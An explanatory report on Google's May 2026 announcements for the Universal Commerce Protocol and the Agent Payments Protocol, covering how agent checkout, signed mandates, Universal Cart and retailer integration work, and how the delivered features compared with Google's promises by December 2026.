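# Google's May 2026 expansion of the Universal Commerce Protocol and the Agent Payments Protocol

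## What Google announced in May 2026 and how online payment works

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) are open standards for purchases that AI software makes, or helps to make, for a person. This software, called a shopping agent, searches for products, builds an order and may complete the purchase. UCP defines how an agent and a shop exchange product data, carts, checkouts and orders. AP2 defines how a shopper's permission to buy and pay becomes a signed record that a shop or a payment company can check. Google created AP2 and developed UCP with a group of retailers, and other companies can build on both.

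On 19 May 2026, at its I/O developer conference, Google announced Universal Cart, a shopping cart that holds items from many retailers, and plans to use both protocols more widely. The next day, at Google Marketing Live, its event for advertisers, it added details for retailers. The plans below come from two Google posts, *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop* (2026) and *How we're helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* (2026).

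For UCP:

- Universal Cart, which uses UCP for checkout, would reach Google Search and the Gemini app (Google's AI assistant) in the US "this summer", with YouTube and Gmail to follow.
- Google would open its UCP-powered checkout, a feature for buying from a retailer inside a Google product, in Canada and Australia "in the coming months" and in the UK later.
- The same checkout would come to YouTube in the US, including Shopping ads there, and to Direct Offers, a format in which brands show exclusive promotions.
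- Shoppers would be able to book hotels in AI Mode, the conversational form of Google Search, and order food delivery from a conversation in Google Maps.
- Google Pay would gain buy-now-pay-later options from Affirm and Klarna.

For AP2:

- Google would begin bringing the protocol to its own products "in the coming months", starting with Gemini Spark, a personal AI agent that works on tasks in the background.
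- Shoppers would tell the agent which brands and products they want and how much it may spend, and the agent would buy only when a purchase met those terms.
- Shopper and merchant would have the same record to look at if an item had to go back.

### Two different kinds of expansion

Both lists are mainly about Google's products. For UCP, Google promised to extend its own checkout to new countries, services and industries. Google's help page for merchants describes UCP as the open standard and UCP-powered checkout as a Google feature available only to selected merchants. In *Under the Hood*, Handa and Gupta (2026), the Google executives who introduced the standard, called Google's checkout the "first reference implementation", meaning a working example for others to follow. To join it, a retailer needs an account in Merchant Center, Google's system for product listings, and has to fill in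 an interest form. UCP itself is vendor-neutral, so a Canadian shop could build UCP support for another company's agent without waiting for Google's expansion.

In May, Google committed to using AP2 in its own products, but it named only one product and gave no firm date. The protocol's newest version, 0.2, was already three weeks old. Google had released it on 28 April (Google, *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*), adding "Human Not Present" payments, in which an agent pays while the shopper is away, following instructions the shopper approved beforehand. Google's example was an agent that buys limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. On the same day, Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes open standards, and the alliance announced work on agent payments that would draw on AP2 and on a contribution from Mastercard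 (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

The Next Web's *Google wants to own your entire shopping journey with Universal Cart* (2026) presented an AP2 update as part of the I/O news, although it dated the release to April. It also said the cart was rolling out in the US that day, but Google had said it would roll out in the summer.

The main dates run as follows:

- 16 September 2025: Google released AP2. Weiss (2025), in *Google releases AI payments protocol that includes support for stablecoins*, covered the launch for Fortune. (Stablecoins are digital tokens designed to hold the value of an ordinary currency.)
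- 11 January 2026: Google and its retail partners launched UCP. Two of those partners, Target and Walmart, switched on checkout inside Gemini and AI Mode the same day, according to the marketing trade site PPC Land.
- 19 March 2026: Google announced new UCP capabilities. Gupta (2026), in *AI shopping gets simpler with Universal Commerce Protocol updates*, presented them separately from a simpler sign-up process for merchants on Google's own services.
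- 28 April 2026: Google released AP2 version 0.2 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance.
- 19 and 20 May 2026: Google made the announcements at I/O and Google Marketing Live.
- 15 October 2026: Google launched Universal Cart in the US, in Search and the Gemini app, with a post by Ganapathy (2026), in *An intelligent new shopping cart*.

The cart therefore missed its summer date. The launch post does not mention YouTube or Gmail, according to *Google's Universal Cart reaches US Search and Gemini, but not YouTube* (Rijo, 2026). UCP also has a competitor, the Agentic Commerce Protocol. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published it on 29 September 2025, as PPC Land notes, more than three months before UCP appeared.

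### An ordinary card payment

Both protocols build on the payment system that online shops already use. Suppose a shopper orders two items at $25 each, plus $4 of tax, and types a card number into the shop's checkout page. The shop's payment gateway, the software behind the online payment form, captures the details and passes them to a payment processor, a company that handles card transactions for merchants. The processor forwards them to the merchant's bank, called the acquiring bank, and on to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. The network then sends the issuing bank, which gave the shopper the card, a request to authorise the $54 payment. Congressional Research Service's *How the Credit Card Competition Act of 2023 Could Affect Consumers, Merchants* (2023) describes this sequence. Congressional Research Service's *Credit Card Swipe Fees and Routing Restrictions* (2024) explains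 that the request reaches the right bank because the first six to eight digits of the card number identify the issuer.

The issuing bank approves or declines the payment. If it approves, it places a hold on $54. Its answer travels back along the same chain, from issuer to network to processor to merchant, according to the payment processor Worldpay. The shopper sees a confirmation page within seconds, but the shop has not yet received any money. The banks must first exchange information about the transaction, which is called clearing, and then exchange the money, which is called settlement. *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013) bases this distinction on a briefing by Mastercard officials. The merchant pays a fee on each sale, typically 1% to 3% according to the Congressional Research Service, which is between 54 cents and $1.62 here. With American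 Express and Discover, the chain is shorter because the network also acts as the issuing and acquiring bank.

The issuing bank can't see the shopper place an online order, so it has to judge whether the cardholder is really making the purchase from data such as the card, the merchant and the amount. This uncertainty already costs shops and banks money. Online purchases carry a higher risk of fraud and of chargebacks (payments that the bank reverses after a dispute) than purchases with the card present, and they attract higher fees as a result, according to GAO's *Payment Cards* (2025), a study by the US government's audit office.

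### Merchant of record, token, signature and hash

The merchant of record is the business that is legally the seller and answers for the order, refunds and support. Its identity is obvious on a shop's own website but may be less clear to a shopper inside a Google product. Google stated in May that "the brand stays the merchant of record" whether the shopper pays with Google Pay or moves to the retailer's site. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google launches Universal Cart in the US, with checkout built into Search* that under the October launch, each retailer also remains the seller and handles confirmations and support.

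A payment token stands in for a card number and works only under set conditions, such as at one merchant or for one purchase. A stolen token is therefore much less useful to a thief than a stolen card number. In a sample order in UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* specification, the shop receives the card brand, the last four digits and a token, but never the full card number.

A digital signature is a code that the signer computes from a piece of data with a secret number, the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key was used to sign exactly that data. Under the UCP extension, the shop signs the whole checkout, including the items, prices and total, and publishes its public key. The agent's operator must check the signature before showing the order to the shopper. If somebody changes the total from $54 to $45 on the way, or deletes a single field, the check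 fails. A valid signature shows which key was used to sign which data, but not who controlled the key or whether a person read the order first.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from data. The same data always gives the same hash, even a tiny change gives a different one, and in practice nobody can construct a second order with the same hash as the first. A hash can therefore tie one record to another. UCP's guide to combining the two protocols describes a payment permission that is valid only for the checkout with a particular hash. A fraudster who intercepts the permission can't use it for a different order or raise the amount.

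### What changes when an agent presses "buy"

According to AP2's introductory page, existing payment systems assume that "a human is directly clicking 'buy' on a trusted website". That assumption fails when a shopping agent places the order. Suppose a shopper asks an agent for size 9 running shoes for no more than $100, and the agent orders a $95 pair in size 8 while the shopper is asleep. The issuing bank approves the payment because the card is genuine, the shop is honest and the account has enough money. No step between the checkout page and the bank checks whether the shopper wanted these shoes.

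AP2's developers draw three questions from this. The first, authorisation, is how anyone can verify that the shopper authorised the agent to make this particular purchase. The shop has only a request from software, and a fraudulent program could send an identical one. The second, authenticity, is whether the request reflects what the shopper meant, without mistakes or "hallucinations", the false details that language models sometimes produce. In the example, the shopper did authorise a purchase, but the size is wrong. The third, accountability, is who bears the loss. The page lists several candidates, including the user, the agent's developer, the merchant, the issuing bank, the payment processor and whoever runs the software that coordinates them.

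Google was promoting its own protocol when it framed the problem this way, but others describe it similarly. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) notes that current authentication methods assume direct human interaction and make no provision for delegated actions. *Google I/O 2026* (2026), from the German technology site heise, adds that the law on liability for autonomous purchases remains unclear.

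Of the three, a signed record of permission deals most directly with authorisation, since a shop or bank can check it before any money moves. It helps with authenticity only where the shopper's signed terms cover the relevant detail. A signed requirement for size 9 could have stopped the purchase of the size 8 shoes, but a $100 limit would not have. On accountability, AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the protocol supplies "supporting evidence" that can help payment networks settle who is liable. Who bears the loss still depends on the networks' rules, on contracts and on the law.

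### How the two protocols divide the work

An agent can use the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) to find out what a shop sells, open a checkout, apply a discount code, get a total, place the order and track it afterwards. When the shopper approves a purchase, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) produces mandates, which are signed records that prove what the shopper has authorised. One mandate is for the merchant and covers the goods, and another is for the payment companies and covers the payment.

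AP2 is an optional extension within UCP. Under the UCP specification, it takes effect only when the shop and the agent's operator both declare support, and neither may then fall back to an ordinary checkout for that session. The AP2 FAQ advises merchants who want to sell inside AI Mode and Gemini to adopt UCP, and to add AP2 if they plan for agents that buy when the shopper is absent. A shopper who pays through Universal Cart with a few taps of Google Pay approves the order directly, so the cart's launch in October isn't evidence that Google had begun to use AP2.

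AP2 also works without UCP. The AP2 page gives the example of a payment between two AI agents outside Google's shopping services. Developers can add AP2 to Agent2Agent, an open standard for communication between agents. AP2's sample code includes purchases by card and through x402, a standard for cryptocurrency payments.

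## The Universal Commerce Protocol: from product search to order

In UCP, the "platform" is the company behind the shopping agent or app, and the "business" is the seller, usually a retailer. The common standard lets each company build its side once, so ten platforms and a thousand businesses would need 1,010 implementations instead of up to 10,000 separate connections.

### The shop's profile

A shop that supports UCP publishes a profile, a small file for other software to read, at a fixed path on its own website: `/.well-known/ucp`. An agent that knows the shop's domain name can find the file without any help from the shop. This fragment shortens and combines sample profiles in the Universal Commerce Protocol specification of 25 August 2026, the newest release:

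```json
{
  "ucp": {
    "version": "2026-08-25",
    "services": {
      "dev.ucp.shopping": [
        { "version": "2026-08-25", "transport": "rest" }
      ]
    },
    "capabilities": {
      "dev.ucp.shopping.cart": [ { "version": "2026-08-25" } ],
      "dev.ucp.shopping.checkout": [ { "version": "2026-08-25" } ],
      "dev.ucp.shopping.discount": [
        {
          "extends": [ "dev.ucp.shopping.checkout", "dev.ucp.shopping.cart" ],
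          "version": "2026-08-25"
        }
      ]
    },
    "payment_handlers": {
      "com.google.pay": [ { "id": "gpay", "version": "2026-08-25" } ]
    }
  },
  "keys": [ { "kid": "business_2025", "alg": "ES256" } ]
}
```

- `version`, in its first appearance, is the UCP release that the profile follows. Releases have dates instead of numbers.
- `services` names the industry, here shopping, and `transport` gives the way to send messages, here REST.
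- `capabilities` lists the functions that the shop offers, each with its own version. This shop has a cart and a checkout.
- `extends` marks discounts as an optional addition to the checkout and the cart.
- `payment_handlers` lists the ways to pay, here Google Pay.
- `keys` holds the public keys for checking the shop's signatures. `kid` is the name of a key and `alg` is the signature method.

In a full profile, each capability also has the web address of a schema, a file that defines which fields a message may contain. Every capability name starts with its publisher's domain name written backwards, so the names of UCP's own capabilities start with `dev.ucp`. Before a platform downloads a schema, it must check that the file's address belongs to the domain in the name, so a fraudster can't publish a fake checkout schema under UCP's name from another domain. According to the specification, the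 check establishes "provenance, not trust", meaning that it shows who published a capability, but the platform still has to decide whether to use it.

Each platform has a similar profile and sends the profile's address with every request. The shop can read the profile and reply even if the two companies have never dealt with each other, which UCP's developers call "permissionless onboarding". This is risky because a stranger's request makes the shop's server fetch a file from an address the stranger chose. The server must therefore refuse unencrypted addresses, redirects and, outside local testing, addresses inside private networks. A shop can also keep a list of approved platforms and limit how often it looks up unknown ones.

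### Agreeing on a version and a set of functions

The two sides settle what they can use in four steps:

1. The platform fetches the shop's profile and chooses a UCP release that both support, preferably the newest. A shop that still supports older releases links to a separate profile for each.
2. When a request arrives, the shop reads the platform's profile and keeps every capability that appears in both profiles.
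3. For each capability, the shop picks the latest version that both profiles list. If they have no version in common, the capability drops out.
4. The shop removes any extension that has lost the capability it extends, and repeats this until nothing more drops out.

In the specification's full sample profiles, the shop supports checkout, fulfilment (delivery or collection), discounts and identity linking. The platform supports checkout, fulfilment, order updates and identity linking. They can use only the functions they both support, which are checkout, fulfilment and identity linking. The agent can't submit a discount code, because its operator has not built that function, and the shop can't send order updates through UCP.

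If the two sides have no release in common, the shop returns an error. If they share a release but no capabilities, the purchase can't go ahead through UCP either. In both cases the shop can include a link to its ordinary website, where the shopper can carry on.

### Capabilities, in the order a purchase uses them

A purchase usually starts with the catalog. The Universal Commerce Protocol's core concepts guide lists two catalog capabilities: search, which looks through a shop's products, and lookup, which retrieves a product by its ID. The platform can add context to a request, such as the shopper's country, postcode and preferred currency, or a note such as "looking for a gift under $50". The shop may use these details provisionally to choose results and prices until it has firmer information, such as a delivery address.

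Next, the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Cart Capability* lets an agent hold items in a cart while the shopper is still comparing or undecided. The cart has no payment details, and its totals are estimates. Each cart belongs to one shop, so an agent that buys from three shops needs three carts. Every update replaces the whole cart. To add jeans to a cart that already holds a T-shirt, the agent has to send both items.

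When the shopper decides to buy, the platform opens a checkout and gives the cart's ID. The shop must then use the items in the cart, even if the request lists different ones. If the platform sends the request twice, the shop returns the open checkout instead of creating a second one. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, accepts cart requests without a login in its implementation, according to its *Cart MCP*. An agent can therefore get an estimate before the shopper gives any personal details.

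Identity linking connects a shopper's account at the shop, such as a loyalty account, to the platform. It uses OAuth 2.0, a common standard for giving one service limited access to an account at another. The shopper logs in with the shop and approves specific permissions, such as reading orders or managing a checkout. The platform receives an access token instead of the shopper's password. The shop can then offer payment methods the shopper has saved there, or accept discount codes reserved for logged-in customers.

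A platform can also claim a benefit for a shopper before anyone has verified it. In an example from the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Discount Extension*, the platform claims a benefit for holders of the store's card, and the shop provisionally takes 5% ($2.50) off a $50 order. The shop must not complete the order until it has confirmed the claim, for instance from the card used to pay, or the platform has withdrawn it.

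Checkout turns the chosen items into an order. The shop calculates the price and gives the checkout one of six statuses, which the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability* defines as follows:

| Status | Meaning | What the platform does |
|---|---|---|
| `incomplete` | Something is missing or wrong | Corrects or adds the information |
| `requires_escalation` | The shopper has to supply or approve something | Sends the shopper to the shop's link |
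| `ready_for_complete` | The shop has all it needs | Can submit the order |
| `complete_in_progress` | The shop has accepted the request and is processing it | Waits and checks the status |
| `completed` | The shop has placed the order | Shows the confirmation |
| `canceled` | The session has expired or is no longer valid | Starts again if necessary |

A checkout expires after six hours unless the shop sets another time. Once it reaches `completed`, nobody can change it.

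The order capability covers later events. The shop sends updates to an address in the platform's profile, and it must sign them so that the platform can check where they came from. UCP's sample order is for a suitcase that cost 26,550 cents. It records a delivery to the front door on 11 January and a full refund a day later because the suitcase was defective. An agent that receives these updates can answer questions about a parcel or a refund without searching the shopper's email.

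### Extensions and transports

An extension adds fields to a capability. The discount extension adds a field for discount codes and a list of the reductions the shop has applied. The fulfilment extension adds addresses, parcels and delivery options. A shop that sells only downloads can leave out the fulfilment extension and still use the same checkout.

The platform downloads the schemas for the basic checkout and each active extension, merges them, and checks every message against the result. Other companies can write extensions too. For example, a lender could add an instalment plan to checkout under its own name without asking UCP's governing body to change the standard. The plan would work only when both the shop and the platform support it.

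UCP messages can travel in four ways, and the shop lists the ones it supports in its profile:

- REST uses ordinary web requests between servers.
- MCP, the Model Context Protocol, lets an AI model call outside software as a tool, so "create a checkout" becomes one of the model's available tools.
- A2A, the Agent2Agent protocol, carries messages between the platform's agent and an agent that the shop runs.
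- The embedded option displays the shop's own checkout inside the platform's app.

The choice doesn't affect what the shop sells or how it calculates prices. A retailer might offer REST to a large search company and MCP to smaller developers of AI assistants, with the same checkout system behind both.

### Buying a T-shirt and a pair of jeans

Suppose an agent buys a T-shirt for 2,500 cents and a pair of jeans for 7,500 cents from one shop. These prices come from sample messages in the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Cart Capability* guide for REST, and the delivery prices come from the protocol's *Fulfillment Extension*. The 8% tax on the discounted goods is invented for this example.

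| Step | Checkout status | Total in cents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent puts both items in a cart | None yet | 10,000 (estimate) |
| 2. It adds a code for 20% off each item | None yet | 8,000 (estimate) |
| 3. It opens a checkout with the cart's ID | `incomplete`: no email or delivery address | 8,000 |
| 4. It adds the shopper's email and address | `incomplete`: no delivery option chosen | 8,640 |
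| 5. It chooses standard delivery | `ready_for_complete` | 9,140 |
| 6. The shopper approves and the platform sends the payment token | `complete_in_progress` | 9,140 |
| 7. The shop places the order | `completed` | 9,140 |

At step 2, the shop takes 500 cents off the T-shirt and 1,500 cents off the jeans. It must carry the code over to the checkout at step 3, so the agent doesn't have to enter it again. At step 4, the shop has an address, so it can calculate the tax of 640 cents and offer standard delivery for 500 cents or express for 1,000. The final sum is:

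10,000 − 2,000 + 640 + 500 = 9,140 cents, or $91.40

The platform must show the shop's price lines in the order the shop sent them and may not replace any figure with its own. It can add up the lines as a check. If they came to 9,140 cents but the shop gave a total of 9,410, the platform would still have to display the shop's figures. However, it could not complete the purchase on its own and should either reject the checkout or ask the shopper to review it.

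The order of discounts can change the price. If the shopper also had a $10 voucher, taking 20% off first would reduce the goods from $100 to $80 and then to $70, while taking the voucher off first would give $90 and then $72. The shop chooses the order and can include it in its reply so that the agent can explain the result. If a code has expired, the shop should send a warning for the shopper to see, because the shopper expects a lower price.

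A connection might fail at step 6, after the platform submits the order but before it receives an answer. If the platform then sent the order as a new request, the shopper could pay twice. The platform should first ask the shop for the current status. If that doesn't show whether the order went through, it may resend the same request with the same identification code, which lets the shop recognise the duplicate.

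### When the shopper has to step in

In the example, the shopper approves the order at step 6 even though the checkout is already `ready_for_complete`. That status means the shop has everything it needs, but it doesn't give the agent permission to buy. Under the checkout specification, the agent can fill in the order but must then hand over to a trusted screen that runs on fixed rules, where the shopper reviews the details and places the order. The exception is when both sides support the AP2 extension, which a later section covers.

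Some purchases need the shopper earlier, or on the shop's own website. The shop then sets the status to `requires_escalation` and supplies a link that should open the checkout with the details already filled in. There are two possible reasons:

- The shop needs information that it can't collect through UCP. It might require the shopper to pick a delivery slot on a calendar, for example.
- The order is complete, but the shop's policy or the law requires the shopper to review it. The specification gives the example of a shop that checks all orders over $500.

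The platform should fix any problem it can solve itself, such as a phone number in the wrong format, before it sends the shopper anywhere. The shopper then only has to deal with the remaining problems.

The shopper's bank may also ask for verification when the shop tries to charge the card. In one such scenario in the specification, the shop returns `requires_escalation` with a link to the bank's check, and the platform has to open that link for the shopper.

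Product warnings can also lead to a handover. If a shop marks an allergen notice as a required disclosure, the platform must display it next to the product and may not hide it. A voice assistant without a screen could not display the notice, so it would have to send the shopper to the shop's page.

An agent can't always tell in advance which shops will let it finish an order. In a post on Shopify's developer forum, *Seeking guidance on `complete_checkout` for agentic commerce platform*, a developer described a checkout that the shop's system accepted as valid but refused to complete through the API, sending the shopper to the shop's website instead. The developer compared several merchants' profiles and found nothing to explain why only some let an agent submit the final order. This is one developer's experience with one company's software, but it suggests that a shop whose profile lists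 "checkout" may still not let a shopper complete a purchase inside the agent's app.

### What each release added

UCP has had four releases, according to the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Announcements* (2026):

- 11 January 2026: The first version covered checkout and orders. Discount codes worked only at checkout.
- 23 January 2026: The second version arranged the capabilities in a profile by name instead of in a plain list. Google's *Promo codes and discounts implementation* (2026) notes that discounts still applied only to checkout in this version.
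- 8 April 2026: The third version added carts and catalogs, and it let shops apply discounts to a cart.
- 25 August 2026: The fourth version added a standard method for 3-D Secure 2 checks, structured request constraints and functions for grocery shopping.

Google presented the new cart and catalog functions on 19 March, almost three weeks before the April release. UCP's own announcement gives no totals for the April changes, and two other sources count them differently. Fisher (2026), in *UCP v2026-04-08 Spec Update*, counted 26 new features, 19 documentation updates and 6 breaking changes, which force companies to alter software that already works. Karkusha (2026), in *UCP April 2026*, counted 5 breaking changes, 27 new schemas and 3 new capabilities, a number that matches the cart, catalog search and catalog lookup. Both writers agree that UCP now covered the stages before checkout.

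#### 3-D Secure and request constraints

In 3-D Secure, the bank that issued a card checks that the cardholder is the one making an online payment, for instance by sending a code to their phone. In version 2, the bank can first look at data about the shopper's device and may not need to ask the shopper anything. UCP's payment authentication extension covers both collecting the device data and questioning the shopper. Search Engine Journal's *UCP Releases Spec Update With Schema Changes* describes the method as vendor-neutral, so a platform doesn't have to build a different version for each payment company.

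Request constraints let a shop state its rules before the platform sends a request. For example, a shop might accept a card only with a billing address. Without constraints, the platform might submit the order, receive an error, ask the shopper for the address and submit again. Under the August release, the shop can include the rule in its previous reply, in a form that software can check, so the platform can ask for the address before submitting the order. A shop could also fix the quantity of an item at 100, or lock a discount code negotiated with a particular customer.

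The rules apply only to the next request, and each new reply from the shop replaces them. A request that meets them can still fail if the item has sold out or the bank declines the card.

#### "Independent capability versioning"

Although UCP's August announcement lists "independent capability versioning" among the new features, the Universal Commerce Protocol specification doesn't let a shop update its checkout to a new version and keep an older cart within a single profile. All of UCP's own capabilities and extensions carry the date of the release, even if they haven't changed. If a shop's August profile contains an April cart, the platform must ignore that entry.

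Other companies can version the extensions they write independently of UCP. A retailer could update a loyalty extension on its own schedule and state which UCP releases each version works with. But a shop that wants to keep the April cart must offer a complete April profile alongside the August one.

Two companies on the same UCP release may have different copies of it, because UCP's maintainers can add compatible improvements and corrections after publication without changing the release's date. An older copy lacks these changes but should still work with a newer one.

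#### The cost of updating

Search Engine Journal also lists three breaking changes in the August release, which are a new structure for fulfilment data, a more flexible format for recording buyer consent, and a new place for the public keys in a profile. The April version of the Universal Commerce Protocol specification put these keys under `signing_keys`, but they are now under `keys`. A program that looks only under `signing_keys` will not find them and can't verify the shop's signatures. Shops can avoid a sudden break by keeping an April profile available for platforms that have not updated.

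An agent has to look at a shop's individual capabilities to find out what it can do there, because a newer date in the shop's profile doesn't mean that the shop has any of the new functions. Shopify, for example, announced that its merchants' storefronts support the August release but said that the set of capabilities they offer is unchanged.

### What UCP leaves to others

UCP has no rule for ranking products from different shops. Its catalog search returns products from one shop at a time, and the platform decides which shops to search and whose product to show first. A shop can suggest an order for its payment methods and delivery options, but the platform may rearrange both. The platform can also tell the shop through UCP which advertisement or campaign brought the shopper, but UCP doesn't specify how the shop should divide credit for a sale. It also doesn't limit how advertising may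 influence the ranking.

The basic protocol also gives the shop no proof that the shopper agreed to the purchase, even if the platform signs its requests. The buyer consent extension records the shopper's choices about matters such as the use of personal data, but it doesn't produce a signed approval of an order. UCP relies on AP2 for that approval.

Banks and payment companies still move the money. A payment company such as Google Pay writes a payment handler, which is a set of instructions for paying with its service, and the shop adds its account details to it. The platform follows the instructions to obtain a payment token and passes the token to the shop at the last step of checkout. The shop then charges the shopper through its usual payment processor, and the request for $91.40 goes to the issuing bank through the same chain as any other online card payment.

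## Universal Cart and checkout in new countries, on YouTube and in ads

Universal Cart holds items from many shops, whereas each cart in the last section belongs to one shop. Google keeps the list of items and contacts a shop through UCP when the shopper wants to buy. People in the US have been able to use Universal Cart in Google Search and the Gemini app since 15 October 2026.

### What the cart does

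Google's launch example follows one shopper across two products. The shopper saves a Steve Madden handbag in AI Mode, then adds a Quince sweater and an Ulta Beauty lip gloss in the Gemini app. All three are in the same cart when the shopper comes back. Rijo lists the other functions that Google described:

- Alerts: Google notifies the shopper when a saved item gets cheaper or comes back into stock. The data comes from the Shopping Graph, Google's database of more than 60 billion product listings.
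- Card suggestions: the cart uses the card perks recorded in Google Wallet, where shoppers save their cards, to suggest which one to pay with.
- Promo codes: the cart displays codes that may lower the price.

The launch post doesn't mention the product compatibility check that Google described in May. If a shopper building a PC chose a processor that didn't fit the motherboard, the cart was supposed to point this out and suggest another.

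To buy in Gemini, shoppers must be at least 18, use a personal Google account and keep the app's History setting on, according to Google's *Get help with your shopping in Gemini Apps*. They can't buy products there that require an ID check, such as alcohol and tobacco.

### Paying with Google Pay

Google calls purchases inside its own products "native checkout". They take five steps:

1. The shopper presses "Checkout on Google" in the cart or "Buy now" on a product. Google asks the retailer's server to open a checkout and sends it the items and the shopper's city, state and ZIP code, according to Google's *Native checkout REST API implementation*.
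2. The retailer's server replies with the price and the delivery options.
3. Google displays the order with the address and card saved in Google Pay. The shopper can change the card or the delivery details or apply a discount, and Google sends each change to the retailer.
4. The shopper presses "Pay with GPay", and Google asks the retailer to complete the checkout, as Google's *Native checkout* explains.
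5. The retailer charges the card through its usual payment company and sends the shopper a confirmation.

If Gemini shows "Something went wrong" during a purchase, the order may still have gone through. Google tells shoppers to look for it in their Google account and then check for an email from the retailer. If there is no email, the retailer has no order.

This checkout doesn't yet use the restricted payment tokens described earlier. Google states on its merchant help page that the feature uses "funding primary account numbers", the real numbers of the cards in Google Wallet, and that other forms of payment may follow. *Accept a payment via Google AI*, a guide from the payment company Checkout.com, describes the same restriction. Google Pay encrypts the number before sending it, but whoever decrypts it has a number that could work at other shops.

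### Moving the items to the retailer's site

The other route transfers the items to the retailer's own website, as Google's developer guide *购物车 API 实现* ("Cart API implementation") explains. Google stores the items while the shopper fills the cart, and sends the retailer nothing until the shopper presses the button to check out on the retailer's site. Google then sends one request with all the items for that retailer. The retailer replies with a link to a page with those items already in the cart, and the shopper pays there as usual.

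The transfer goes only from Google to the retailer, and Google takes no part in the payment. Google's *Cart API* recommends this route to retailers partly because it gives them opportunities for "upselling and cross-selling", or offering the shopper a more expensive version or an additional product. Retailers have fewer opportunities to do this when the shopper pays inside Google.

| | Google Pay inside Google | Transfer to the retailer's site |
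|---|---|---|
| Who takes the order | The retailer, through its server | The retailer, on its website |
| Where the shopper pays | On a Google screen | On the retailer's checkout page |
| What the retailer learns | The order and the delivery details | The items, then whatever the shopper enters on the site |
| What Google learns | The order, its total and its progress | The items in the cart; the retailer need not report the order |
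| Who handles returns and support | The retailer | The retailer |
| Main technical work | Functions to create, update and complete a checkout, plus order updates | A function to create a cart |

In its introduction to UCP for retailers, Google promises that they will keep all of their "customer data and relationships", but Google has data about orders too. With native checkout, the retailer must send Google order updates, and the shopper can see the order's status, total and payment method under "My orders" in their Google account. Shoppers who link a store account also let Google see their loyalty information and manage their orders at that store.

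The promise is weakest for shoppers who never buy. On its own website, a retailer can see that somebody left a pair of $150 boots in the cart and may send a reminder or show the person an ad. If the shopper instead keeps the boots in Universal Cart for two weeks and then deletes them, Google knows but has sent the retailer no message. MediaPost's *Google Unveils 'Universal' Cart, Turns Web Into Marketplace* (2026) made the related point on launch day that the cart changes where data about abandoned purchases is stored, and so how advertisers can follow up on them.

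### What a retailer has to set up

Retailers join through the UCP integration hub, a new area of Merchant Center that Google is still rolling out to US merchants. On 16 September, a month before the cart's launch, Southern (2026) reported in *Google UCP Update Lets Merchants Enable Cart Transfer To Site* that Google was adding cart transfer and checkout testing to the hub.

To take part, a retailer must build its side of UCP, fill in an interest form and wait for Google to select it. Google did not disclose on its pages how many merchants it had admitted, according to *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub* (Rijo, 2026). Once selected, the retailer tests its system with simulated orders, publishes its UCP profile and passes a set of checks on the live system. The capabilities in the profile must exactly match the ones it selected in Merchant Center.

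Cart transfer is the option with fewer requirements. Google's *How to start UCP integration in Merchant Center* requires one working function, which creates a cart, and product IDs that match the retailer's listings. The retailer doesn't need a full product feed, product warnings or customer support details.

Native checkout takes more work:

- The retailer builds the three checkout functions and sends order updates to Google.
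- It marks each eligible product with an attribute called `native_commerce`. Without the attribute, the "Buy" button doesn't appear.
- It opens a Google Pay & Wallet Console account and makes sure that its payment company can process Google Pay.
- It agrees to Google's UCP Program Addendum, an additional contract. Google's support team then reviews the integration before it goes live.

Retailers with unusual branding or a complicated checkout can ask Google to approve an embedded version, which shows their own checkout page inside Google. A third option in the hub, linking a shopper's store account, is marked "coming soon". Google already offers account linking with some retailers, so the label seems to apply only to the new sign-up tool.

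Google's cart requirements lag behind the protocol. Google last updated its cart guide on 5 October, six weeks after UCP's August release, but still asks retailers to support the April version. A retailer that offers only an August profile would have to add an April one to work with Google's cart.

### One cart, but a payment for each retailer

Google's technical guides suggest that a shopper can't pay for everything in Universal Cart at once, though some coverage suggests otherwise. Schwartz (2026) wrote in *Universal Cart Launches In Google Search* that people can add products from multiple merchants and "check out in a single" cart.

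A native checkout opens on one retailer's server, and every item in it must carry an ID from that retailer's product feed. "Pay with GPay" completes only that checkout. Ulta and Steve Madden, for example, cannot sell or charge for each other's goods. In May, PPC Land likewise described the new function as multi-item purchases "from the same retailer".

A marketplace could solve this by charging the shopper once and dividing the money among its sellers. With Google, each retailer remains the seller and charges the card itself. Google could in principle let one button start several checkouts, but the shopper's bank would still receive a separate payment request from each retailer.

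The handbag, sweater and lip gloss in Google's example therefore appear to need three purchases, each with its own confirmation and possibly its own delivery charge. This follows from how the checkout works, though Google doesn't state it outright in its guides.

A single payment can cover several products from one shop. Search Engine Journal notes that before the March 2026 update, an agent buying three products from one shop needed three separate transactions. That limit may still apply outside the US. ChannelNews' *Google Taps Aussie Retailers For AI Shopping Checkout Push* reported that Australian shoppers would start with single-item purchases.

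### What Google promised and what it delivered

| Item | Promise in May 2026 | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Cart in US Search and Gemini | "This summer" | Launched on 15 October |
| Universal Cart on YouTube and in Gmail | After Search and Gemini | Missing from the October launch; no later launch confirmed |
| Checkout in Canada | "In the coming months" | Expansion reported on 5 November |
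| Checkout in Australia | "In the coming months" | On Google's help page by 1 December |
| Checkout in the UK | Later | Google's help pages conflict; no launch confirmed |
| Checkout in Shopping ads on YouTube | "Soon" | YouTube ads beta reported on 16 September; full launch not confirmed |
| Checkout in Direct Offers | "Soon" | Unknown |
| Affirm and Klarna in Google Pay | No date | Instalments available in the US for some purchases; Google's help page names neither company |

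#### Canada, Australia and the UK

Google promised UCP-powered checkout in these three countries, but Universal Cart has launched only in the US. An Australian shopper may therefore be able to buy a product in AI Mode without a cart that collects items from different shops. Adrian Vallelonga, a Google executive in Australia, told ChannelNews that the cart would eventually work across merchants and Google products there.

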